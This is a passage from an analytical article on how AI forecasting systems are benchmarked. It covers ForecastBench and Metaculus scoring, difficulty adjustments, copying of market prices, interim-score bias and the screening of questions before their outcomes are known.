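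ForecastBench started in 2024, so its three-year forecasts come due in 2027 at the earliest and its ten-year forecasts in 2034. Only the five horizons of up to a year, out of eight, have any results so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's reports of October 2025 and July 2026 give accuracy separately for market and dataset questions, but not for each horizon. The institute publishes the forecasts, so other researchers could calculate how much the systems differ in accuracy at each of those five horizons.

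On Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found that both language models and market prices generally became more accurate as events approached. Several leading models were more accurate than the market long before resolution but less accurate close to it. The researchers attribute this change to traders incorporating breaking news faster than the models did.

Part of the models' disadvantage comes from the test itself, because they relied on a shared search agent and couldn't look for late developments themselves. Some sports markets also stay open during a match, when traders can watch the score change. Yang and colleagues left all forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results because those forecasts mostly reflected access to live information.

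We can still learn something about the models from this finding, because their prompts included recent market prices. A model that copied an up-to-date price would have matched the market. The models that fell behind must have either received outdated prices or moved their forecasts away from good ones.

A comparison with the market doesn't show whether AI systems differ more from each other at long horizons or at short ones. The most direct evidence comes from FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). The company tested Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning effort in two harnesses (the software that lets a model search, read pages and use other tools), its own and one from the model's developer. On questions with 30 days left, the two were tied (p = 0.95). With 60 days left, the developer's harness had a Brier score of 0.154, while FutureSearch's stayed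 between 0.143 and 0.145 (p = 0.03).

This suggests that differences widen with the horizon, but the evidence is weak. A significant gap at 60 days and none at 30 doesn't prove that the gap grew. If both comparisons were about equally precise, a change this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. FutureSearch was also testing its own product. The developer's harness did better on 51% of all questions but lost on average because its worst misses were larger, so a few questions could have decided the result.

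*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examined how the context in a prompt affects predictions about territorial conflicts. The context harmed predictions most between one week and one month before resolution, when news coverage was densest. At six months or more, all versions of the prompt led to similar errors. The study compared different prompts on the same models, so it shows only that differences in information may matter less at long horizons.

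*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) found a large difference between scoring models on their final prediction of an economic statistic and scoring them at a one-day horizon. On the study's scale, zero means as accurate as the consensus of economists that Bloomberg collects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from −0.029 on its final prediction to −0.132 at the one-day horizon, while GPT-5 fell only from 0.004 to −0.017, so the gap between the two more than tripled. The top two models also swapped places, although the difference between them was well within the margin of error.

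These results don't establish whether the spread between AI systems widens or narrows as the horizon lengthens. The currency example suggests that it depends on how the systems differ. The spread should be widest near resolution if they differ mainly in how quickly they find news, and further out if they differ mainly in judgement. None of these studies measures the spread at horizons of a year or more, where judgement probably matters most.

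### Slow answers or short questions

A test of judgement at long horizons may not produce results until the tested systems are obsolete. GPT-5 first took part in ForecastBench on 31 August 2025, so its one-year forecasts came due on 31 August 2026. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for agents built on GPT-6 models.

Market questions can take even longer to resolve. Superforecasters answered 90 of them in July 2024, and only 57 had resolved by August 2026, according to Dominus. ForecastBench's first evaluation included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which few organisers still need to compare.

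Slow results also make it hard to improve a system. FutureSearch notes that a developer who changes a prompt during a live tournament waits months to learn whether it helped. By then the news, the questions and the competing bots have also changed. Pastcasting avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that leaks of later information make its results difficult to trust.

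Short-term questions let evaluators compare AI systems sooner, but they may not test the forecasting ability that users need. Good Judgment objects that Metaculus's tournament questions are all short-term, "which necessarily limits the conclusions". According to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026), most questions in the spring season were due to resolve by 8 May, and the latest by 31 May. A government planning a power station or a pension system needs forecasts for years ahead, and a tournament that ends within months can't show which AI system makes the best ones.

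Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters being superior, but its objection about horizons doesn't depend on that. In FutureSearch's comparison, a test with only 30-day questions would have missed the difference at 60 days. The objection limits any conclusion drawn from short questions, including the conclusion from earlier seasons that professional forecasters were better than bots, but it doesn't imply that humans would win at longer horizons.

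Some users also need short-horizon forecasts. A company that wants to forecast next quarter's revenue gains little from knowing which system is best at ten-year questions. Good Judgment itself proposes a competition with varied horizons that lets forecasters update their forecasts. If organisers published separate results for each horizon, users could look at the horizon that matches their decision, and short-horizon results could come out before the longer questions resolve.

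### Scores before all the questions have resolved

Most live evaluations publish scores while some questions are still open. Leaving out the open questions can bias the result, because the questions that resolve early are not a random sample.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen within 200 days. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, and if it happens, it is equally likely to do so on any of the 200 days. After 50 days, about five events have happened, and those questions have resolved Yes. None has resolved No, because the other events could still happen in the remaining 150 days. An interim score that counts only resolved questions would therefore favour systems that assign too high a probability to Yes.

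| Forecast for every question | Brier score after 50 days | Expected Brier score after 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 40% (too high) | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Organisers can remove this bias by counting a question only after its deadline, even if the answer was clear earlier. ForecastBench's dataset questions don't have this bias because their resolution dates are fixed, but market questions can have it. For example, "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", which ForecastBench took from the platform Manifold, could resolve Yes at any time but can't resolve No until the deadline.

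ForecastBench originally scored market questions that were still open against the latest crowd forecast. This reduces the bias towards Yes and removes much of the luck in a single outcome. Karger and colleagues justify it by arguing that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as resolution approaches.

Scoring a system against the crowd's forecast works badly when the system has information that the crowd lacks. If an event has an 80% probability and the crowd's forecast is 60%, a system that correctly forecasts 80% gets a provisional score of 0.04, while one that copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. Once the question resolves, the expected scores are 0.16 for the first system and 0.20 for the copier. The provisional ranking corrects itself before then only if the crowd moves towards 80%. Crowd-based scores are therefore least trustworthy at long horizons, when organisers most need a substitute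 for the outcome.

ForecastBench also waits around 50 days before adding a new model to its main leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues report that it takes about that many days of forecasts to estimate a model's performance reliably. GPT-5, which entered on 31 August 2025, was due to appear on 20 October.

The 50 days come from a stability analysis, which examines how much rankings change as more questions resolve. According to Dominus's summary, the stability of the market rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, apparently measured as a correlation, and about 70% of the systems in the top quarter after 50 days stay there. The 50-day rankings therefore give a reasonable but imperfect idea of which systems are strong. If the later rankings also include the early questions, some of the agreement comes from counting the same questions in both.

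A system's ranking may be stable only for short horizons. After 50 days, only the 7-day and 30-day versions of a new system's dataset questions have reached their resolution dates. A system that finds the latest data quickly but has poor long-term judgement could rank high at that point and keep that rank until enough of its longer forecasts resolve.

The preliminary leaderboard depends even more on short questions. It covers only dataset questions and lists a system once at least 225 of them have resolved, which the Forecasting Research Institute says typically takes about ten days. By then, only the seven-day versions have resolved. In July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on this board. The institute expected many of them to stay ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions after the full 50 days, because its stability analysis suggested that early results were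 robust.

In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objected to citing this board as evidence that AI had caught up, and compared it to grading only the multiple-choice part of an exam. Superforecasters then still led the nearest AI system on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. Cassi's system overtook them on those questions by July, so the early board did point in the right direction. But the superforecasters' market score came only from July 2024 questions that had resolved within two years, while the AI systems had answered later questions.

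## Comparing systems that answered different questions

A leaderboard that runs for years has to rank systems that never answered the same questions, because new models arrive, old ones drop out, and the human forecasters may have taken part only once. Bo and colleagues note that when forecasters choose their own questions, as they did in the Good Judgment Project, their average Brier scores depend on which ones they chose.

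### How easy questions flatter a weaker system

Suppose system A always forecasts an event's true probability, and system B's forecasts are always ten percentage points too high. A answers 20 questions about events with a 5% probability and 80 about events with a 40% probability. B answers 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second.

| Questions | A's expected Brier score | B's expected Brier score |
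|---|---|---|
| Event probability 5% | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Event probability 40% | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| The set each system answered | 0.202 | 0.096 |

A is better on both kinds of question, but B's average looks twice as good.

The same thing happens with real forecasters. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, which also develops forecasting systems, lists the results of 23 superforecasters from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. One had a Brier score of 0.050 on 20 market questions, and another had 0.100 on 30. The market price would have scored 0.053 on the first person's questions and 0.171 on the second's. So the second superforecaster, despite the worse score, beat the market by more than any of the other 22, while the first barely beat it.

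### Ways to adjust for difficulty

A skill score compares a system with a reference forecast on the same questions. The usual formula is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to the reference's. The skill score corrects for difficulty only if the reference also does worse on hard questions. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 on every question, so with that as the reference, B in the example would still have a much higher skill score than A, 0.62 to 0.19.

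A market price is a better reference. If the market's prices are always five points too high, the market's Brier score is 0.204 on A's questions and 0.089 on B's. The skill scores are then 0.01 for A and −0.08 for B, which ranks them correctly. However, B would have scored −0.04 on A's questions with the same ten-point error, because the formula divides by the market's Brier score, which is higher there. Subtracting the market's score instead avoids this problem. A then beats the market by 0.0025 and B loses to it by 0.0075, whichever set they answer.

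ForecastBench's main leaderboard uses this subtraction for its market questions. A question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Subtracting it also removes much of the luck, because a surprising outcome raises the market's error too. If an event with a market price of 10% happens, a system that forecast 12% has a Brier score of 0.77 but an adjusted score of −0.04.

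Metaculus compares forecasters with each other using a peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score on a question and everyone else's. If three forecasters say 80%, 60% and 50% and the event happens, their peer scores are 38, −5 and −33. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so nobody gains from an easy question that everyone gets right.

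Peer scores depend on the strength of the opposition. The Metaculus community forecast averages 14.8 against the site's users, but a bot that scores 14.8 in a bot tournament was compared with other bots. Metaculus therefore combines head-to-head results into a single skill score for its continuous leaderboard of models, with GPT-4o fixed at zero.

A two-way fixed effects model handles changing opponents in a similar way. It assumes that

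score = system effect + question effect + noise,

and estimates all the effects together. To see how it compares A with B, add a system C that answered both sets and is always 20 points too high. C scores 0.242 on A's questions, which is 0.04 worse than A, and 0.126 on B's questions, which is 0.03 worse than B. So A is better than B by 0.01, although the two have no questions in common.

If the comparisons of A with C and B with C each have a standard error of 0.01, the resulting comparison of A with B has a standard error of 0.014. This comparison is also accurate only if C's skill stays the same. Suppose B's questions came a year later, when C's training data was out of date, and this made C's score 0.02 worse. The statistical model would overestimate the difficulty of B's questions, and B would appear to be 0.01 better than A. To guard against this, ForecastBench stops using a model to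 estimate difficulty a year after its training data ends, and Metaculus counts only the forecasts from a model's first year.

ForecastBench uses fixed effects for its dataset questions, which have no market price. On a second leaderboard, for models without tools, it also uses them for market questions. The institute told Dominus that a current market price is a fair standard only for systems that are allowed to look things up.

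### How well the adjustments work

The Forecasting Research Institute tested its method in a simulation, where the true skill of each forecaster is known. Dominus summarises the results from the institute's technical report:

| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

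With twenty systems, a rank correlation of 0.64 means that a system is typically ranked about five places from its true position. At 0.91 the error is about two and a half places, so adjacent systems on the leaderboard can still easily be in the wrong order. The institute designed both the simulation and the winning score, but it did include scenarios in which the questions that were hard for the market differed from those that were hard for the forecasters, where subtracting the market's score should work worst.

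Dominus looked for that problem in ForecastBench's real data. The adjustment assumes that when the market's error rises by one unit, everyone else's rises by the same amount, but the average entry's error rose by only about 0.67. If the market's error is 0.05 higher on one set of questions, the average entry gains about 0.016 in adjusted score just by answering that set, which is almost as large as the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market (0.017).

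Some of this effect is luck, because a system that hedges more than the market loses less when something surprising happens. But Dominus also sorted the questions by their price, which doesn't depend on the outcome, and found the same pattern. Relative to the market, the average entry scored 0.035 better on the most uncertain questions than on the most settled ones. The difference was 0.013 among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. The bias nearly cancels out over the superforecasters' own questions, so correcting it would change their score by only 0.0006.

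### Why adjustment cannot add discrimination

Difficulty adjustment makes a comparison fairer when systems answered different questions. It does nothing when they answered the same ones. Write Sᵢⱼ for system i's score on question j, and cⱼ for the difficulty that the organiser subtracts. If every system answers the same n questions, the adjusted average of system i is

Σ(Sᵢⱼ − cⱼ)/n = ΣSᵢⱼ/n − Σcⱼ/n.

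The last term is the same for every system, so the adjustment doesn't change the systems' ranking or the gaps between their scores. It also doesn't change the difference between two systems on any single question, so a paired test gives the same p-value. A question on which all systems make the same forecast contributes nothing to the comparison, with or without the adjustment.

The same rule applies to peer scores. When the same N forecasters answer every question, a forecaster's peer score equals 100 × N/(N − 1) times the difference between their logarithmic score and the average of all N. The two scores therefore rank the forecasters identically.

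Vaticinus checked this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. The models in each round answered the same market questions, and ranking them by how far they beat the market always gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score. For the 23 superforecasters, who had answered different questions, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.36. After a fixed effects model adjusted for the questions, plain Brier scores and scores relative to the market again gave the same results, because subtracting cⱼ from every score on question j lowers the estimated question effect by cⱼ and leaves the system effects unchanged.

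To make some questions count for more, an organiser has to multiply scores rather than subtract from them, as item response models do with discrimination weights. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes methods from item response models down to z-scores. A z-score subtracts the average score on a question and divides by the spread of the scores. Dividing by the spread gives the most weight to questions on which forecasters' scores hardly differ, which is roughly the opposite of weighting by discrimination.

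### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, systems can see each market question's price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Its forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 was the best language model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

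Copying the market price improves the scores of most language models without research tools because the price is more accurate than their own forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without the price. In Dominus's analysis, their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models lost accuracy by departing from it.

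Dominus then compared every entry that had at least 50 resolved market questions with the market. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%. The test used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt, so even an entry that copied the prompt's price exactly would be expected to lose. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym and states no interests, is therefore slightly wrong to say that these entries lost to the price they were shown. Against that older price, 204 of 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than copying it would have, though Dominus didn't test those gaps for significance.

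Two entries came close to clearly beating even the newer price. Cassi AI's best system was ahead of it by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast by 0.017 (p = 0.017), before any correction for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's chosen standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out in July because it led on largely the same data.

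A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often arrive at a similar number. The superforecasters also saw the prices and used them, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". But a forecast gets the same score whether it was copied from the price or reached independently.

A question that comes with a market price mostly tests whether a system departs from the price at the right times. Systems that stay near the price get nearly the same scores, so the question hardly separates them. By the earlier formula, detecting a one-percentage-point error takes 78,400 questions when each event has a 50% probability. If only some systems are given the price, the question separates those systems from the rest very well, but the gap reflects their access to the price rather than their forecasting skill.

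Organisers can leave the market price out of the prompt, but a system with web access may find it anyway. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which superforecasters and an AI system forecast US interest rate decisions. The AI system matched the market, and before one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment also says its forecasters beat the market before the September 2025 decision by staying at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That is a Brier advantage of at most 0.01 on a single decision.

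Metaculus hides the community forecast for a period after a question opens, but it can't hide forecasts on other platforms. If another platform is running a market on the same event, an organiser who wants independent forecasts needs a different question. When a market price is unavoidable, Dominus suggests marking on the leaderboard the score a system would get by copying that price. This takes no extra work and shows readers which systems improved on the price.

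### Scoring only the edge over the crowd

A more ambitious proposal is to rank systems by their edge, the amount by which they beat the market or the crowd. Prophet Arena and AIA Forecaster both use the market as a standard, although neither ranks systems by a simple difference in scores. An edge of zero means that a system did no better than the market or crowd, so the measure helps users who can see the market price for free decide whether to pay for a forecast.

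But ranking systems by edge doesn't penalise copying the market price. When all systems answer the same questions, it gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, as the proof above shows. Vaticinus reports a July 2024 round in which the market beat all 130 model configurations, so every edge was negative. A version of GPT-4o with the market price in its prompt ranked first, and 14 of the top 15 configurations had the price.

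*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* proposes measuring how much a forecast improves on the price when the two are combined. The analyst fits a logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the log-odds of the price, then a second one that also uses the log-odds of the system's forecast. The gain in average log-likelihood is the information the forecast adds, and it is zero for a system that only copies the price. Even a useless extra variable always improves the fit a little, so the analyst subtracts 1/(2N) from the gain, where N is the number of questions.

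By this measure, the models added about 0.001 per forecast and the superforecasters about 0.09. Over 50 questions, a gain of 0.09 per forecast multiplies the probability given to the actual outcomes by roughly 90, compared with using the price alone, and a gain of 0.001 multiplies it by about 1.05. The models' gain did not rise between 2024 and 2026.

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in one round, and on those questions the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.004 to 0.177. The analysis also seems to use the older price as its reference, because it gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the superforecasters' questions, while Dominus, using the newer price, gets 0.100 on almost the same ones. If so, the superforecasters had access to ten more days of news than the price reflected. Most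 of the models couldn't search for that news, so their failure to add information is weak evidence about systems that do research. Systems from outside teams, many of which search the web, added 0.004 on average, but that advantage disappears when their best round is excluded.

The measure is also poor at ranking individual systems. When Vaticinus split the questions into random halves, the measure's rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. Because the regression rescales each system's forecasts, it can make an overconfident system look better than it is. Vaticinus therefore recommends the measure only for groups of systems, and alongside the Brier score. An organiser who wants to rank systems by independent forecasting ability still needs questions whose answers can't be copied.

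### The dispute over the 2024 superforecasters

The institute's claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters depends on adjusting for question difficulty, because the two sides answered different questions. The human score is based on 39 superforecasters and, by Dominus's count, 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions. The overall score is the plain average of the two category scores, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

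Good Judgment objects that improving AI systems are being compared with an old set of superforecasters' forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company also says that those forecasts show superforecasters at less than their best, because they had too many questions and too little time, and did not work in teams. About eight people answered each question on average, while even a small commission at Good Judgment involves 16 or more. Research from the Good Judgment Project had found that teams forecast better than individuals working alone.

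Good Judgment's remaining complaints are about the questions. AI developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions and can build systems around them, whereas the superforecasters had not seen them before. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, also differ little from dataset questions. Good Judgment would rather ask questions that decision-makers have nominated.

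The Forecasting Research Institute lists some of the same concerns among its caveats. It wrote that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the data fit parity better than an AI lead. It also treats the superforecasters' median as a reference point rather than an upper limit on accuracy.

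How much the age of the baseline matters depends on the type of question. On market questions, both superforecasters and Cassi's system can be compared with the market price. The superforecasters beat it by 0.017 in 2024, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on later questions. Comparing those numbers assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. The comparison understates Cassi's skill if AI traders have since made prices more accurate, and overstates it if the later questions attracted less careful trading. Even if the assumption holds, the difference of 0.005 is small compared with its margin of error, which is about 0.024 if the two published intervals are treated as independent.

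On dataset questions, systems that answered different questions are linked by a chain of models that answered overlapping sets. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its position relative to them was entirely extrapolated. Newer systems are even further from the superforecasters along the chain.

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier Index on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The index fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions to the adjusted score before converting it, and that average rose by 37%. Rankings on a given day are unaffected, but an index from April is not comparable with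 one from August.

The article also stated that the index is strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and published an addendum explaining why it does not affect the ranking.

A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post objected that comparing one model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters is unfair to the model, since a median is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts. That was a reasonable complaint about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

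Extrapolation is unnecessary if people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, as they do in Metaculus's tournaments. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that these professionals led the bots by a large margin, but that finding came from earlier seasons, and the lead shrank to almost nothing in the spring and summer. Ranked individually, the professionals would still have taken nine of the top ten places in the spring and, according to Wilson, six in the summer.

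Like Good Judgment, Metaculus has a commercial interest here, since it lists Pro Forecasters among its services. But a shrinking human lead does not help promote those forecasters, so Metaculus's results are somewhat more persuasive than Good Judgment's reports about its own client work.

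## Screening questions before their outcomes are known

An organiser can measure how well a question separates strong forecasters from weak ones only after it resolves, when it is too late to decide whether to ask it. Before then, they can look at a market price or a trial forecast, how much competent forecasters disagree, and how much a forecast changes with more research. These signs help, but an organiser who relies on any one of them will also choose some questions that don't test skill.

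### Signs available in advance

If a market price is close to 0 or 1, most forecasters will give nearly the same answer. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, according to Dominus. Dropping these would leave about 125 of the 250 market questions in each round.

A mid-range price doesn't prove that a question is useful, since a market on a fair coin toss would also stay at 50%. The price can also be badly wrong. InGame, a trade publication, describes a study of the prediction market Kalshi in which one class of contracts traded at around 46% but resolved Yes only 21% of the time. On those contracts, the average squared error of a system that always says 21% is lower than that of a system that copies the price, by (0.46 − 0.21)² = 0.0625. That is a large gap, but a developer can produce it with one fixed correction and no knowledge of the events.

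Two forecasters must disagree for a question to separate them, but disagreement alone is not enough. If A forecasts a and B forecasts b for an event with probability p, B's expected Brier score minus A's is

(b − p)² − (a − p)² = (b − a)(a + b − 2p).

If an event has a 50% chance of happening, forecasts of 40% and 60% are equally wrong. The expected difference between their scores is zero, so the question adds only noise to the comparison.

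Vague wording also causes disagreement. Bosse and colleagues warn question-writing agents against asking whether Putin and Zelensky will meet without defining a meeting. Suppose two forecasters both see a 10% chance of a meeting in person and a 30% chance of at least a video call. One may answer 10% and the other 30%, although they agree on both probabilities. Which of them scores better then depends on how the resolver interprets "meet".

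When a question is worded precisely, forecasters can miss a detail that decides the answer. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a question on whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. They were already on strike, but had started on 13 October, so that strike didn't count. Partway through its research, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the question had already been decided as Yes. It then noticed the start date and settled on 72%, and the outcome was No. A system that missed the date would have forecast nearly 100%. That disagreement would have shown which system read more carefully, rather than which understood Nigerian labour politics better.

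Even when forecasters really disagree, the less informed side can score better. Metaculus gives the example of a question about how its own bots would place in a forecasting cup. The Pros, who knew that two of the bots ranked 277th and 299th at the time, forecast 0.7%. The competing bots failed to find those rankings, and their forecasts, which were optimistic about AI progress, came to 81%. The outcome was Yes, which gives the bots about 475 head-to-head points. In a season of 100 questions, that result would move the average by almost five points.

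Gains from research are the most direct sign that a question can tell systems apart, because they show that effort can improve a forecast. Bosse and colleagues' instructions contrast the price of bitcoin with a contested election. A forecaster can work out a probability for bitcoin from option prices, but further research is unlikely to change it much. For the election, there are always more polls and trends to interpret. Gains from research can still mislead, as they would on the bitcoin question. Forecasts made with research would be much better than those made without it, but every system that looks up the option prices would end up with the same forecast.

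Before the outcome is known, an organiser can see whether research changed a forecast but not whether it improved it. To measure how often research helps, Wang and colleagues compared the average Brier score of their eight models on each of 287 questions with 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. Research moved the average from worse than 0.25 to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. On another 76, it stayed worse than 0.25. In one case, all the published predictions of a film's opening revenue were too high, so the agents that read them became confident in a wrong number.

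Disagreement between systems is a better sign that a question will tell them apart if the organiser already knows which systems are stronger. If the strong systems forecast s, the weak ones forecast w, and s is the true probability, the expected gap in Brier score is (w − s)². The organiser can rank systems by their past results, and FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* proposes a way to rank them without any outcomes. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, but together they imply, implausibly, that if Russia did invade another European country, it would very probably invade Austria. FutureSearch had a model correct forecasts like these and measured how much they changed.

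The most accurate of nine agents needed changes of 0.96 percentage points per question to make its forecasts consistent, and the least accurate needed 2.04. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. However, nine agents is a small sample, and an agent that always says 50% would look perfectly consistent. An organiser who relies on the estimate (w − s)² also assumes that the strong systems are right, and so will undervalue questions on which those systems make the same mistake.

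### Sets in which most questions resolve No

Most forecasting questions ask whether something will change by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. In Metaculus's second-quarter 2025 bot tournament, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, compared with 70% on its main feed. Similar shares resolved No in the evaluation set drawn from news events in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) and in the Polymarket statistics in Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*. In *Hindcast* (2026), Ye, Dineen and colleagues found an even higher share in their own sample of Polymarket questions.

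| Question set | Resolved No | Brier score for always forecasting the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus main feed | 70% | 0.21 |
| FutureSearch's 1,499 questions | 71% | 0.21 |
| News questions, July 2024 to January 2026 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Polymarket, all resolved markets | 73% | 0.20 |
| Metaculus bot tournament, Q2 2025 | 80% | 0.16 |
| *Hindcast*'s Polymarket sample | 83% | 0.14 |

A system that leans towards No gains from a set in which most answers are No, even if it can't tell one question from another. Suppose half the events in a set have a 10% probability and half have 30%. System L always says 20%. System Y ranks the events correctly but is always 15 points too high, so it says 25% and 45%. Compared with forecasts that match the true probabilities, L's expected Brier score is worse by 0.01 per question and Y's by 0.0225. If the probabilities were 40% and 60% instead, L's score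 would be worse by 0.10 and Y's still by only 0.0225.

The gain from knowing the base rate can be as large as the gain from reading the questions. On the later half of the questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, always forecasting the base rate scored 0.216, which is 0.034 better than always saying 50%. Four Claude models without web search scored 0.183 to 0.192, a further gain of 0.024 to 0.033. The small model Qwen 7B scored 0.234, worse than always forecasting the base rate.

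Most of the models in FutureSearch's test leaned in the other direction, with average forecasts between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Gaps of that size add at least 0.006 to 0.016 to a Brier score. A developer could remove much of this error by lowering every forecast by about ten percentage points, which would raise the system's leaderboard rank without improving its analysis of any event.

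Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions asking whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No. Their examples include EU policy deadlines and the ratification of collective agreements between Canada Post and a union. Knowing that institutions are slow is a real forecasting skill, but a hundred such questions mostly test that one rule over and over.

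Predicting the exceptions requires more knowledge. Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling bill without holding it, and Liptay and colleagues' Opus agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2025. Their best system gave it 70%, because Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit and wanted an achievement to present there. The bill passed 12 days before the summit. One outcome can't prove that 70% was the better forecast, but the question tested whether a system could recognize when the usual rule might fail.

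Comparing systems with the market price removes most of the reward for leaning towards No, if the price reflects the base rate. Protos reports that a bot buying only No contracts on Polymarket lost money, even though about 73% of the markets resolve No.

### Balancing by outcome

Selecting roughly equal numbers of questions that resolved Yes and No prevents a constant guess from scoring well, but it also changes the right probability for every question. Ye and colleagues balanced their set this way, reducing it to 106 questions that resolved Yes and 110 that resolved No.

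Suppose five questions in six resolve No, and the organiser keeps every Yes question and a random fifth of the No questions. Among the kept questions with event probability p, the share that resolve Yes is then p/(p + 0.2(1 − p)) instead of p.

| Event probability | Share resolving Yes after balancing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 80% | 95% |

A system that correctly forecasts 10% now looks as if its forecasts are far too low. Its expected Brier score on those questions is 0.30, while a system that forecasts 30% gets 0.23. Without the balancing, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.13. Dropping a question gives it a weight of zero, so the formula is the same as for weights that depend on outcomes.

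Statisticians call this effect the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch and colleagues simulated one forecaster who used all the predictable information about a quantity and another who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the second's was 6.96. When they counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the second forecaster scored better despite exaggerating every forecast.

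*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping questions by forecast instead of by outcome. An organiser can do this before the questions resolve, for example by taking equal numbers with market prices of 0–20%, 20–40% and so on. If the prices are roughly right, about half the questions will resolve Yes, and an honest 10% is still the best forecast for an event with a 10% chance. The organiser can also reverse the wording of a random half of the questions, so that "Will the treaty be ratified?" becomes "Will the treaty fail to be ratified?" This also brings the base rate to about 50% without using the outcomes. A system that always forecasts 20% would then score 0.34, but one that recognises the status quo in either wording keeps its advantage.

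Ye and colleagues also used the outcomes in an earlier step, when they kept only markets for which Reddit posts from before the close strongly supported the side that later won. Wang and colleagues object that this favours questions that can already be answered from the archive. It also removes upsets, so a system that is too confident in the prevailing opinion looks better than it should. Search improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models Ye and colleagues tested, but part of that gain comes from choosing questions where the posts pointed to the right answer.

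### FutureSearch's pipeline

Bosse and colleagues screened questions on a large scale without using the outcomes. AI agents did most of the screening in late September and early October 2025, and the questions were due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December.

1. The researchers collected 2,500 texts as starting points: 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500.
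2. An agent with web access read each text and proposed up to seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073. Without web access, models tended to suggest events that had already been postponed and to invent sources.
3. Another agent rewrote each question with defined terms, exact dates and a source for the outcome. It aimed for event probabilities between 30% and 70% and could change numerical thresholds to get there.
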